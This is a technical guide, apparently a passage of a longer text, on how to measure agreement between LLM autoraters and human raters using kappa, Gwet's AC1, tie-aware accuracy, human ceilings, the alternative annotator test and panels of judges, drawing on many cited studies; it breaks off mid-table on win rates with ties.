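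Two reports on the human ratings in MT-Bench show why chance-corrected figures are useful. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports 82.7% agreement between people and an alpha of 0.478. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports 66% agreement and a Fleiss's kappa of 0.49 for a sample of 120 comparisons. The chance-corrected figures nearly match, although the percentages are 17 points apart. Different treatment of ties would explain the gap in percentages, though neither paper tests this.

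### When one label dominates

Kappa can be low even when raters agree almost all the time. Suppose two systems are so similar that nearly every comparison is a tie:

| Human label | Autorater: tie | Autorater: win |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | 88 | 5 |
| Win | 5 | 2 |

Exact agreement is 90%, but two raters who each say tie 93% of the time would agree on 87% of comparisons by chance. Kappa is therefore only 0.23. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. If both labels were equally common, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

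Two alternatives to kappa estimate chance agreement differently. Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) assumes all labels are equally likely and gives 0.80 for this table. Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate that shrinks as one label becomes more common, and gives 0.89. A related coefficient, AC2, handles ordered labels. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports kappa, PABAK and AC1 together for this reason.

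Researchers disagree about whether kappa is reliable when one label is much more common than the others. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses kappa on the grounds that it is robust to this imbalance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that the imbalance can lower kappa and alpha even when judges often agree, and also reports raw agreement.

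The autorater found only two of the seven wins that human raters recorded, a real weakness that the low kappa reflects. Its labels are still usually right, and the high AC1 reflects that strength. Evaluations of two similar systems often produce tables like this one, and publishing the whole table lets readers see both the missed wins and the high overall agreement.

Kappa is undefined when two raters give every item the same single score. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, two annotators gave all 28 issues the top score for one quality. Their agreement was perfect, but statistics that depend on variation were undefined. Software output may not show this. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* records such cases as 0, which a reader could mistake for agreement no better than chance.

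### Why correlation handles ties badly

Some researchers use a rank correlation instead of kappa. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* uses Kendall's tau because autoraters and people often use the same scale differently. Tau compares the number of item pairs that two sets of scores put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders, and it ranges from −1 to 1. Its variants differ in how they treat ties, but none of the standard ones gives a grader credit for recognizing that two items are equally good.

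Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, show the problem with six translations and two automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations:

| Translation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| First metric | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Second metric | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The six translations form 15 pairs. The first metric gets one pair wrong, reversing translations 5 and 6. The second gets six wrong because it predicts no ties among the four translations that people scored equally.

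Most existing variants nevertheless score the second metric higher. The original version of tau gives the first metric 0.47 and the second 0.60. Three versions from machine-translation competitions give 0.78 and a perfect 1.0, because they ignore pairs that people scored equally, and the second metric makes all its mistakes on those pairs. The widely used tau-b, which is also the version in the rubric study, barely distinguishes the two metrics, giving 0.78 and 0.77.

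A correlation is also undefined when all the scores in a group are equal, and software usually drops that group from the average. Deutsch and colleagues showed that this can inflate the average. When they rounded one metric's scores into a few broad bands, many translations that were hard to tell apart became tied. The difficult groups dropped out, and the average correlation rose by a large margin even though the metric had become less precise.

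Their remedy is tie-aware pairwise accuracy:

tie-aware pairwise accuracy = (pairs ranked correctly + ties predicted correctly) / all pairs

The first metric scores 14 / 15, or 93%, and the second 9 / 15, or 60%. Tie-aware pairwise accuracy is always defined and counts every pair. When raters compare two outputs directly, each comparison is already a pair, so this measure equals exact agreement, which is 57% for the table of 100 comparisons.

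Deutsch and colleagues also separate a grader's performance on ties from its performance on winners. In the table of 100, the person agreed with 6 of the autorater's 15 ties, a precision of 40%. The autorater found 6 of the person's 30 ties, a recall of 20%. Random labels with the same totals would have produced 4.5 shared ties on average, so this autorater is little better than chance at recognizing a tie, even though it usually picks the right winner. An evaluator can try to improve this by changing the tie threshold, which is called tie calibration. Without this calibration, tie-aware accuracy penalizes graders whose fine-grained scores almost never tie.

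### Finding a fair human ceiling

To judge the 57% fairly, the evaluator should compare it with a human ceiling measured the same way. If the ceiling is the agreement between individual raters, the evaluator should also measure the autorater's agreement with individual raters.

Many studies compare the autorater with a majority label, which is easier to agree with than one person's label because individual mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose three people each choose the correct one of two labels 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 68% of items, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Their majority label is correct 89.6% of the time, so a fourth person of the same ability agrees with it on about 74% of items. An autorater exactly as good as a person would also agree with the majority label about 74% of the time, and would seem six points better than a person if compared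 with the 68% agreement between two people.

*RouterWorld* (2026), a study of how to choose which language model answers a question, had six experts label 150 items. The autorater's kappa with the experts' majority label was 0.835, the same as the experts' Fleiss's kappa with one another. *RouterWorld* concludes that the autorater is as reliable as a person. However, two experts matched each other on 95.0% of items on average, while the autorater matched the majority label on only 92.0%, even though a majority label is easier to match than one expert's label.

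*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour by AI systems, uses individual annotators' labels to measure both the autorater's agreement with humans and humans' agreement with each other. The autorater agreed with individual annotators on 86.7% of labels (kappa 0.71), and pairs of annotators agreed on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). Patwardhan and colleagues also used individual ratings for both comparisons, averaging over all pairs of experts who had graded the same output.

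Another fair method is to leave out one annotator at a time, form a consensus from the others' labels, and check whether the autorater or the omitted annotator is closer to it. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) did this with four people who rated 40 statements by the stance they expressed, which makes 160 comparisons. The language model was closer to the other three raters' average in 36 comparisons, the omitted annotator was closer in 10, and 114 were ties. Since each statement appears four times with the same model label, the researchers also combined the results by statement. The model did better on 21 statements, people did better on 4, and 15 were ties.

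That result doesn't necessarily mean the model understood the statements better. A rater who avoids the ends of the scale can be closer to the average rating than a person with strong but reasonable views.

The human raters should also have the same information as the autorater. Nakamura and colleagues labelled texts from 14 political science studies themselves and did not discuss difficult cases, because discussion could have produced shared rules that the language models were not given. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the people who wrote the exam tasks also graded answers, but the human agreement figures exclude their grades because they knew what solution they had intended.

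Some published ceilings describe the average of several raters instead of a single rater. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of its nine annotators, but an intraclass correlation of 0.996 for the average of all nine ratings, which is more stable than any one of them. The difference is much larger with less reliable raters. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.50, the average of nine has a reliability of 0.90. An evaluator who compares an autorater with individual raters should use the single-rater ceiling.

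With only a few raters, the ceiling set by human agreement is uncertain. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) handles this well by giving a 95% interval for the autorater's kappa and comparing it with the kappas for all ten pairs of its five experts. This comparison shows whether the autorater falls within the range of ordinary human disagreement.

An autorater can score above the human ceiling. In the earlier example, people agree with each other 68% of the time, but an autorater that was always correct would agree with each person 80% of the time. A score above the ceiling can therefore mean that the autorater makes fewer random mistakes than a person does.

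### Testing whether an autorater could replace a rater

The alternative annotator test turns the leave-one-out method into a yes-or-no decision. Calderon and colleagues designed it to show whether an autorater is a reasonable substitute for recruiting another human annotator. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Set aside one annotator. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the autorater, and what share gave the same label as the absent annotator.
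2. Count the share of items on which the autorater did at least as well as the absent annotator, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the autorater. Equal results count for both.
3. Test whether the autorater's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the lower cost of the autorater.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for the number of tests.
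5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of annotators for whom the autorater succeeded. It passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

Suppose two people label a comparison a win, a third labels it a tie, and the autorater labels it a win. If the person who chose tie is left out, the autorater matches both of the remaining people and the person left out matches neither, so only the autorater gets credit. If one of the people who chose win is left out, that person and the autorater each match one of the remaining two, so both get credit.

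Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. With a margin of 0.2 and enough items, an autorater that does at least as well as an expert on 70% of items can pass even if the expert does at least as well as the autorater on 85%. Passing shows that the autorater is good enough given its lower cost, which is a weaker claim than that it is as good as a person.

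*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a typical result, a winning rate of 0.67 with three annotators, 120 questions and a margin of 0.1. This rate means that the autorater succeeded against two of the three annotators, not that it was 67% accurate.

A failure is also hard to interpret without the details. None of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tested passed on MT-Bench in the main experiment, although GPT-4o did at least as well as the excluded annotator on 77% of items on average. Each comparison had only about two human labels, so excluding one annotator usually left a single person's label to compare against. A single label is noisy, which makes it hard for any autorater to show a significant advantage.

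When an autorater passes the test, the result applies only to the kind of output tested. In the study by Nagl and colleagues, autoraters from two providers passed the test on legal answers written by people. An evaluator who wants to grade answers written by AI systems would need to run the test on those answers.

The original test requires the same annotators to label every item, which large projects rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the autorater's, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%, so if alpha among the humans is 0.50, alpha with the autorater included may fall no lower than 0.45. Autoraters passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset.

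The permitted loss grows with human disagreement, so a useless autorater can pass the test when people barely agree. In simulations, an autorater that answered at random sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1, but never when it was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs had a lower alpha. An evaluator with such a dataset should first find out why people disagree.

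### When several ratings are defensible

People may disagree because the question has more than one reasonable answer. Suppose raters are asked which of two replies is more helpful, a short, direct one or a thorough one. A rater could reasonably choose either, depending on what "helpful" means. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). Most evaluations make each rater choose one answer and then combine the answers into a single gold label, which the autorater must match.

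Guerdan and colleagues object that a forced choice discards information that no later calculation can recover. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. Each person might consider only their chosen answer acceptable, or everyone might consider both acceptable, with more of them happening to choose A. Most people would consider an autorater's choice of B unacceptable in the first case and nobody would in the second, but the recorded labels are identical. The researchers prove that, in their model of how raters answer, one can infer from the labels which answers people considered acceptable only if the instructions specify what to do when several apply.

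Their main remedy is to write such instructions, for example by adding a clearly defined "tie" or "maybe" option. Where that is impossible, raters should mark every answer they consider reasonable, and the researchers call these answers a response set. The evaluator then calculates how often people and the autorater include each answer, and averages the squared differences between those rates. An autorater can't gain by accepting every answer, because this measure penalizes it wherever people reject one.

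If an evaluator has a large set of forced choices, collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items can be enough to estimate how one relates to the other. If that is impossible, the researchers recommend comparing the full distribution of human answers with the autorater's, rather than only the most common human answer.

The researchers tested these ideas on 11 rating tasks with eight language models as autoraters. On a task about toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh in agreement with forced-choice labels. When the researchers instead used response sets to decide which comments a moderator should remove, Mistral Small was best, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched human decisions 30% less well. The rankings changed because people and models resolve unclear cases differently when they must choose one answer. Models also differ from one another in how they resolve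 such cases. On a test of fluent writing, the estimated chance that a model would also have accepted the positive answer after choosing the negative one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53.

The 30% figure depends on an assumption about how often people who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated the human response sets using a range of rates. When the rate was low, the best forced-choice measure did almost as well as response sets. The error can therefore be large, but the experiments don't establish how large it is in a typical evaluation. Response sets may also take people more effort, which makes each human rating more expensive.

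Autoraters tend to agree less with human raters when the humans disagree with one another. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. On a yes-or-no question, an autorater matched the most common human label 93% of the time when all five people chose it, but 75.5% of the time when only two did. Nakamura and colleagues found that language models disagreed with people, and with one another, mostly on texts that also divided their three human coders. Clearer instructions increased agreement both among people and between people and models, which suggests that some apparent autorater errors come from unclear instructions.

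In 33 of the 100 comparisons in the table, one side gave a tie and the other picked a winner. Response sets would show which of these disagreements people consider acceptable. Raters using a seven-point scale should also be told whether "about the same" covers pairs where the better output depends on what the user wants. Otherwise, a pair of equally good reports and a pair of reports that suit different readers could both score 0, although only the first pair is evidence that the systems are of comparable quality.

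## How closely strong autoraters agree with people

People often disagree with one another on seven-point comparisons, most of all when the two systems are close in quality. In 2023, Meta compared its Llama 2 chat models with other chatbots on more than 4,000 prompts, and three people graded each pair of responses for helpfulness on a seven-point scale. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on the models compared. It was higher when one model clearly won, as Llama 2's 34B model did against Falcon-40B, than when the models were close, as when the largest Llama 2 model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%.

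Today's models are far stronger, but human raters still find it hard to compare similar systems. They agree with each other less than when they compare a strong system with a weak one, so an autorater has less human agreement to match.

### Human preferences and correct answers

Since 2024, autoraters have become much better at recognizing correct answers but only slightly better at predicting human preferences. Norman and colleagues tested 21 of them on 2,391 comparisons with human preferences from MT-Bench, 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness from JudgeBench, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench in which one response is labelled "better". The table shows Cohen's kappa between each of five autoraters and those labels.

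| Autorater | Released | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |

On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 has almost three times the kappa of GPT-4o, but on MT-Bench its kappa is only 0.04 higher. The likely reason is that MT-Bench's human labels are too noisy for a better autorater to score much higher. Calderon and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.49 between people on a sample of MT-Bench comparisons.

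Autoraters with almost the same raw agreement can also differ in kappa. Five of the 21 autoraters had raw agreement between 84.5% and 85.1% on MT-Bench, and their kappas ranged from 0.46 to 0.51.

An autorater's rank on one dataset is a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, partly because the MT-Bench kappas are so close together that a tiny difference moves a model several places. Evaluators who choose an autorater from a public leaderboard should therefore test it on their own kind of task.

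### Checkable criteria and open-ended quality

How well an autorater agrees with people depends heavily on how far the task leaves room for opinion. Four studies cover the range:

- Singh and colleagues had three experts grade one deliverable for each of 50 professional tasks, and compared their pass or fail verdicts with those of GPT-6 Luna.
- *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* compared autoraters with five experts. One of its scores rates the structure of an answer on five levels.
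- Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested up to ten autoraters on each of several datasets. They calculated a human ceiling for two of these. PandaLM contains pairs of responses to general instructions, and Judge's Verdict contains answers to technical questions, which raters grade at three levels.
- *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a field experiment on how people work with AI. Pairs of trained raters graded the documents that participants produced, without seeing the autorater's scores.

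| Task | Items | Kappa between people | Kappa between autorater and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual criteria for professional files | Criteria from 50 tasks | 0.996 | 0.91 |
| PandaLM preferences | 894 pairs | 0.920 | 0.753 (best autorater) |
| Structure of scientific answers | 135 answers | 0.74 to 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Judge's Verdict answers | 200 answers | 0.562 | 0.620 (best autorater) |
| Documents from the field experiment | 61 documents | 0.21 | −0.40 and −0.21 (two sets of raters) |

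The studies use different versions of kappa, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. The best autorater on PandaLM has a higher kappa than the best on Judge's Verdict, but it falls well short of people, while the best on Judge's Verdict slightly exceeds the human ceiling. An evaluator who looked only at the autoraters' kappas would wrongly conclude that they can better stand in for a person on PandaLM.

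Some of the gap on PandaLM may arise because most of the autoraters were small or mid-sized open models. Yang and colleagues also removed the pairs that most annotators had called ties, which probably raised the human ceiling. Upgrading the autorater didn't reliably help. Across four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, none of the nine tests between consecutive releases showed a statistically significant difference.

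For the professional files, the experts also saw the task's input files, but the autorater did not. The autorater still agreed closely with the experts, which suggests that the written criteria contain nearly everything a grader needs.

The autorater's raw agreement with experts was 96.2%, compared with 99.8% between experts. This means the autorater disagreed with an expert on about one verdict in 26, while two experts disagreed on about one in 500. Most of the autorater's errors were lenient. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that experts had failed and failed 2.1% of those they had passed. It sometimes gave credit when the right value appeared in the file but the model gave a different one as its answer, and it sometimes rejected equivalent wording that experts accepted. Singh and colleagues selected mainly important criteria with a balanced mix of passes and fails, so the error rate on minor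 formatting checks could be different.

The field experiment's documents are at the other extreme. Kappa was negative, meaning that the autorater agreed with people less than chance would predict, and its ratings were systematically more generous than theirs. But the human raters agreed little with each other (0.21), and improving the autorater would not change that. The evaluator would first need to define a good document more clearly or accept that people's preferences differ.

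### Why consistency is not validity

An autorater is consistent if it gives the same verdict when it grades the same outputs again. It is valid if its verdicts reflect the quality the evaluator wants to measure. A program that always prefers the longer response would be perfectly consistent but wrong whenever the shorter response was better.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* gives an extreme example of a model that scores consistently but agrees poorly with people. Llama-3-8B scored 300 responses three times each on a scale from 0 to 100, and gave 97.3% of them the same score every time. Its correlation with the average human score was only 0.275, and its scores were 23 points too high on average. Disagreement among the human raters cannot explain the low correlation, because the average correlation between two of them was 0.967. Llama-3-8B is a small, old model, so this example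 is weak evidence about how far consistency and agreement with people differ in current autoraters.

Larger models can have the same problem in a milder form. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test–retest reliability above 0.95. But when given every pair in both orders, it chose one of the two positions 62.5% of the time, rather than the 50% expected without position bias. Repeating the comparisons in the same order would not have revealed this bias.

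Agreement between different autoraters is stronger evidence than one autorater's agreement with itself, but neither shows that autoraters agree with people. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked GPT-5.4 to analyse freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three autoraters (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then graded how thorough each step of the analysis was. The human evaluation covered 22 cases. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 between the autoraters and only 0.09 between the students. Yet each autorater's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average score, from 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.33 for GPT-5.5.

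Raina and colleagues conclude that the autoraters are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. The autoraters were reliable on thoroughness but not on conciseness, where their alpha was only 0.08. The conclusion about validity needs qualifying because the human scores are a weak standard. Almost all were 4 or 5 out of 5, and although the students were within one point of each other 87% of the time, their small differences showed little consistent pattern.

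If one student's scores have a reliability of 0.09, the average of three students' scores has a reliability of roughly 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or 0.23. Even an autorater that measured true quality perfectly would then have a correlation of only about √0.23, or 0.48, with that average. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is below that limit, but much closer to it than to 1. The study gives no good reason to trust the autoraters on this task, but it also can't show that they are as poor as the correlations suggest.

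A larger study, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), found the same pattern on several kinds of text. It graded 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion from seven public benchmarks, using three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The table shows quadratic-weighted kappa for the three language models and a decision model called Jev on the datasets with graded levels.

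| Texts | Between autoraters | Autoraters with human labels | One human rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | Not available |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Single dialogue turns (FED) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues (FED) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Dialogue replies (USR, Topical-Chat) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
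| Dialogue replies (USR, PersonaChat) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On all seven, the autoraters agree with one another more than with the human labels. On four of the seven, their kappa with the labels is still higher than that of one person with the others, although the comparison slightly favours the autoraters because the label they are compared with averages one more human rating. On the essays, they are far below the human raters, a difference that cannot be seen from the agreement between autoraters.

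Results on HelpSteer2 show that high agreement between autoraters can be misleading. The three language models matched the human rating exactly on 39% to 55% of its items, while giving the same answer every time would have matched it on 60%.

Another mistake is to use the rate of human agreement on one task as the ceiling for a different task. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of AI systems for emotional support, had three autoraters compare responses. Each pair of autoraters gave the same label (win, tie or loss) on 66% to 76% of comparisons. The study's reference point is human agreement on MT-Bench, about 63% with ties included. But people may agree more or less about emotional support than about MT-Bench questions, so that figure is not a ceiling for this task. Agreement between autoraters can show that a result doesn't depend on the choice of model, but only human labels for the same task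 can show that it reflects what people value.

### Large and small differences in quality

An average agreement rate combines easy comparisons with hard ones. *ReFigBench* separates them by how far apart the autorater scored the two slides on a 100-point scale. GPT-5.4 agreed with people on 72.4% of the 2,990 comparisons in which the person chose a winner, but the rate varied greatly with the score difference. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical mix of comparisons for two systems closer in quality.

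| Score difference | Agreement | Share of comparisons in ReFigBench | Share for two closer systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 46.7% | 10% | 30% |
| 2 to under 5 | 58.2% | 20% | 30% |
| 5 to under 10 | 70.2% | 27% | 25% |
| 10 or more | 87.0% | 42% | 15% |

With the mix in the last column, overall agreement would fall from 72.4% to 62.1%, even though the autorater's accuracy at each score difference would stay the same. The data already show part of this effect. Agreement was 65.1% when the two slides came from the same model with different tools, and 75.3% when they came from different models or different software around the model.

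Averaging more runs helps mainly where the difference is already clear. When the researchers averaged three runs, overall agreement rose to 75.1%, and agreement on differences of ten points or more rose to 90.9%. Agreement on differences under two points was still only 53.2%. Those comparisons are hard because the slides are of similar quality, which repeated grading can't change.

*ReFigBench* concludes that the autorater agrees with people more than people agree with each other, because human annotators matched on only 59.1% of the comparisons that more than one of them graded. This evidence is weak because there were only 154 such comparisons, so the true rate of human agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 67%. The paper also does not state whether the 59.1% includes ties. If it does, it should be compared with the autorater's agreement on all three labels, which was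 between 51% and 53%.

Autorater errors matter more as the leading models' scores converge. On the hardest criteria in the tests by Singh and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 56.6%, Gemini 4 Carbon 54.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 53.0%, and the differences were not statistically significant. The autorater's error rate of 3.8% per criterion is larger than the 2.3-point gap between first and second place, so errors that mostly benefit one model could create a gap of that size or hide one.

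An autorater's agreement rate on pairs of one strong and one weak response therefore may not apply to a comparison of two recent models. The human-labelled sample should come from the two systems being compared. The human ceiling must come from that sample too, because people also agree less with each other on close pairs.

### Why a panel helps less than its size suggests

A common way to improve an autorater is to replace it with a majority vote among several models. The majority becomes more accurate as models are added if each model is right more often than not and their errors are independent, but language models tend to make the same errors.

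Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main test used 1,000 pairs of sentences, and each model had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the most common label among 100 human annotators. Kohli recorded which items each model got wrong, calculated the average correlation between two models' errors, and used it to estimate the effective number of independent votes:

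effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation. Nine models supply nine effective votes if r is 0 and only one if r is 1. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine models supplied 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Five of them would supply about 2. Adding more models cannot raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, unless the new ones make different errors.

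The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that nine independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two similar tests, the panel did worse than the best single model, scoring 77.7% against 84.2% on one and 88.7% against 91.2% on the other. More elaborate voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one.

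All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. An evaluator who sent only the disputed items to human reviewers would have missed these 29 errors.

There are two reasons not to dismiss panels entirely. First, finding the best single model requires checking all of them against human labels. The nine models in the main test were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel's 72.0% was a clear improvement on choosing one at random. Second, Kohli deliberately included many items on which the 100 annotators were divided, so some of the models' shared "errors" are answers that a large minority of people also gave.

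The correlation also appears in other tasks and models. On RewardBench, where the models chose the better of two responses, Kohli found 2.0 effective votes. Rao and Callison-Burch found the same problem with newer autoraters. In the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models repeated its answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated those errors too. Passing uncertain items from a decision model to a language model saved money, but because the models shared errors, it improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single autorater.

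A panel of one model sampled several times gains even less. In the study by Yang and colleagues, a small Qwen3 model made almost the same errors every time, and its accuracy on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

Most evaluators would gain more from spending money on human labels than on a larger panel of autoraters, because labels let them find the best single autorater and measure its errors. A second autorater from another developer is still a useful check on whether a result depends on one model's biases, as long as evaluators don't treat agreement between the two as independent confirmation.

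### What the wording of the rubric changes

Rubrics are the written instructions and criteria that graders follow, and changing them can raise or lower agreement even if the model stays the same. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* tested this on school essays and on responses to instructions, with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as autoraters. The researchers kept the human ratings fixed and changed only the autorater's rubric. In the edited version, the autorater graded each criterion in a separate request, with added context and three examples, one each of high, medium and low quality.

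The edits helped GPT-4o more than Llama. For word choice in one set of essays, GPT-4o's agreement with people (Kendall's tau) rose from 0.452 with separate requests alone to 0.554 with the full edits, while Llama's fell from 0.547 to 0.507. Rubric wording that suits one model may not suit another, so an evaluator who changes the autorater should test the rubric again.

The original rubric for essays given a single overall score included 10 to 18 sample essays. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 0.437 to 0.387 but hardly changed Llama's.

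Splitting quality into separate criteria can also reduce agreement if the rule for recombining them is too strict. In the study, one essay counted as better than another only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. An essay with much better ideas but slightly worse spelling would not win, although a person might well prefer it overall. Such conservative rules tended to lower agreement, as did more complex criteria.

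Both models date from 2024, and presentation details may matter less now. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their language models on single criteria, on whole rubrics and with more reasoning effort. Accuracy changed somewhat, but none of these changes removed the errors that the autoraters shared. Wording may have caused a different problem, because the autoraters read the researchers' versions of the rubrics, while the human raters had followed each benchmark's original instructions. On six of the seven datasets with graded levels, Jev and all three language models gave lower scores than people on average. The researchers suggest that unwritten conventions among the human raters could explain this. A person who has graded hundreds of essays by language learners knows which small mistakes to overlook, but an autorater doesn't have that information unless the rubric includes it.

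The most effective change is often to replace a general question about quality with specific facts to check, as the professional file criteria do. However, the autorater then checks only what someone thought to write down, so a report can satisfy every criterion and still be less useful than the report it is compared with.

### Agreement on single items and on rankings

An autorater that often disagrees with people on single comparisons can still rank systems in nearly the same order as they do. In *ReFigBench*, the autorater agreed with people on 72.4% of single comparisons, but its average scores for the ten systems had a correlation of 0.958 with the human ratings. Each average covers 1,000 slides, so errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out.

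Suppose people prefer A on 70% of prompts and B on 30%, with no ties. An autorater agrees with them 72% of the time, whichever system they prefer. It will then prefer A on 0.70 × 0.72 + 0.30 × 0.28, or 58.8% of prompts. The autorater ranks the two systems correctly but understates A's win rate by 11.2 percentage points.

Other studies show the same contrast. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had people and a group of autoraters rate 300 responses for several traits. For single responses, the correlation between human and autorater ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the ratings for each of the 25 models raised the correlation for guardedness to 0.78. The researchers chose the 300 responses to cover a wide range of scores, which makes high correlations easier to achieve.

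GPT-5.4 wrote its legal analyses under three different sets of instructions, and the law students and the autoraters also ranked the three sets in the same order for thoroughness. With only three items, however, two groups would agree on the full order by chance one time in six.

High rank correlations are also easier to achieve when the systems differ widely. The ten systems in *ReFigBench* span 590 points on the human rating scale, which works like Elo ratings in chess. The four best systems are 281 points ahead of the fifth. An autorater that got only these large gaps right would have a high correlation.

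The autorater did less well on the close pairs. The researchers tested five combinations of model and software, each with a general method and with specialized slide-making tools. People rated the specialized version higher in four of the five cases. The autorater reversed the order in two of those, for Claude Opus 4.6 and MiMo-v2.5. The Claude reversal means little because people rated the two versions almost equally, but for MiMo-v2.5 the gap in human ratings was 40 points.

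People and the autorater probably differed because people rewarded slides that looked right, while the autorater's rubric gave a quarter of its points to how easy the slide was to edit. The specialized tools made slides harder to edit. Testing more slides would not correct this difference, because it is one-sided.

A high correlation across many systems is therefore weak evidence that an autorater can compare two similar ones. It can rank the other systems perfectly and still misjudge the difference between these two. The evaluator needs human labels on outputs from both systems, and should check how often the autorater disagrees with people and whether its errors favour one system. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* checked for this kind of bias between its experimental groups. Its autorater scored documents too high, but the size of the error did not differ significantly between groups.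 With only 61 documents, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

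## Turning scores into a win rate with ties as half wins

Suppose an autorater compares systems A and B on 500 prompts and returns these signed scores:

| Signed score | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 20 | 50 | 190 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 40 |

With the tie threshold at 0, the strictest setting, A has 260 wins (52%), 60 ties (12%) and 180 losses (36%).

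### Five summaries of the same scores

The common ways to summarize these results differ mainly in how much a tie is worth.

| Measure | Calculation | Result for A | Value of a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins-only rate | 260 / 500 | 52% | Nothing |
| Half-tie win rate | (260 + 30) / 500 | 58% | Half a win |
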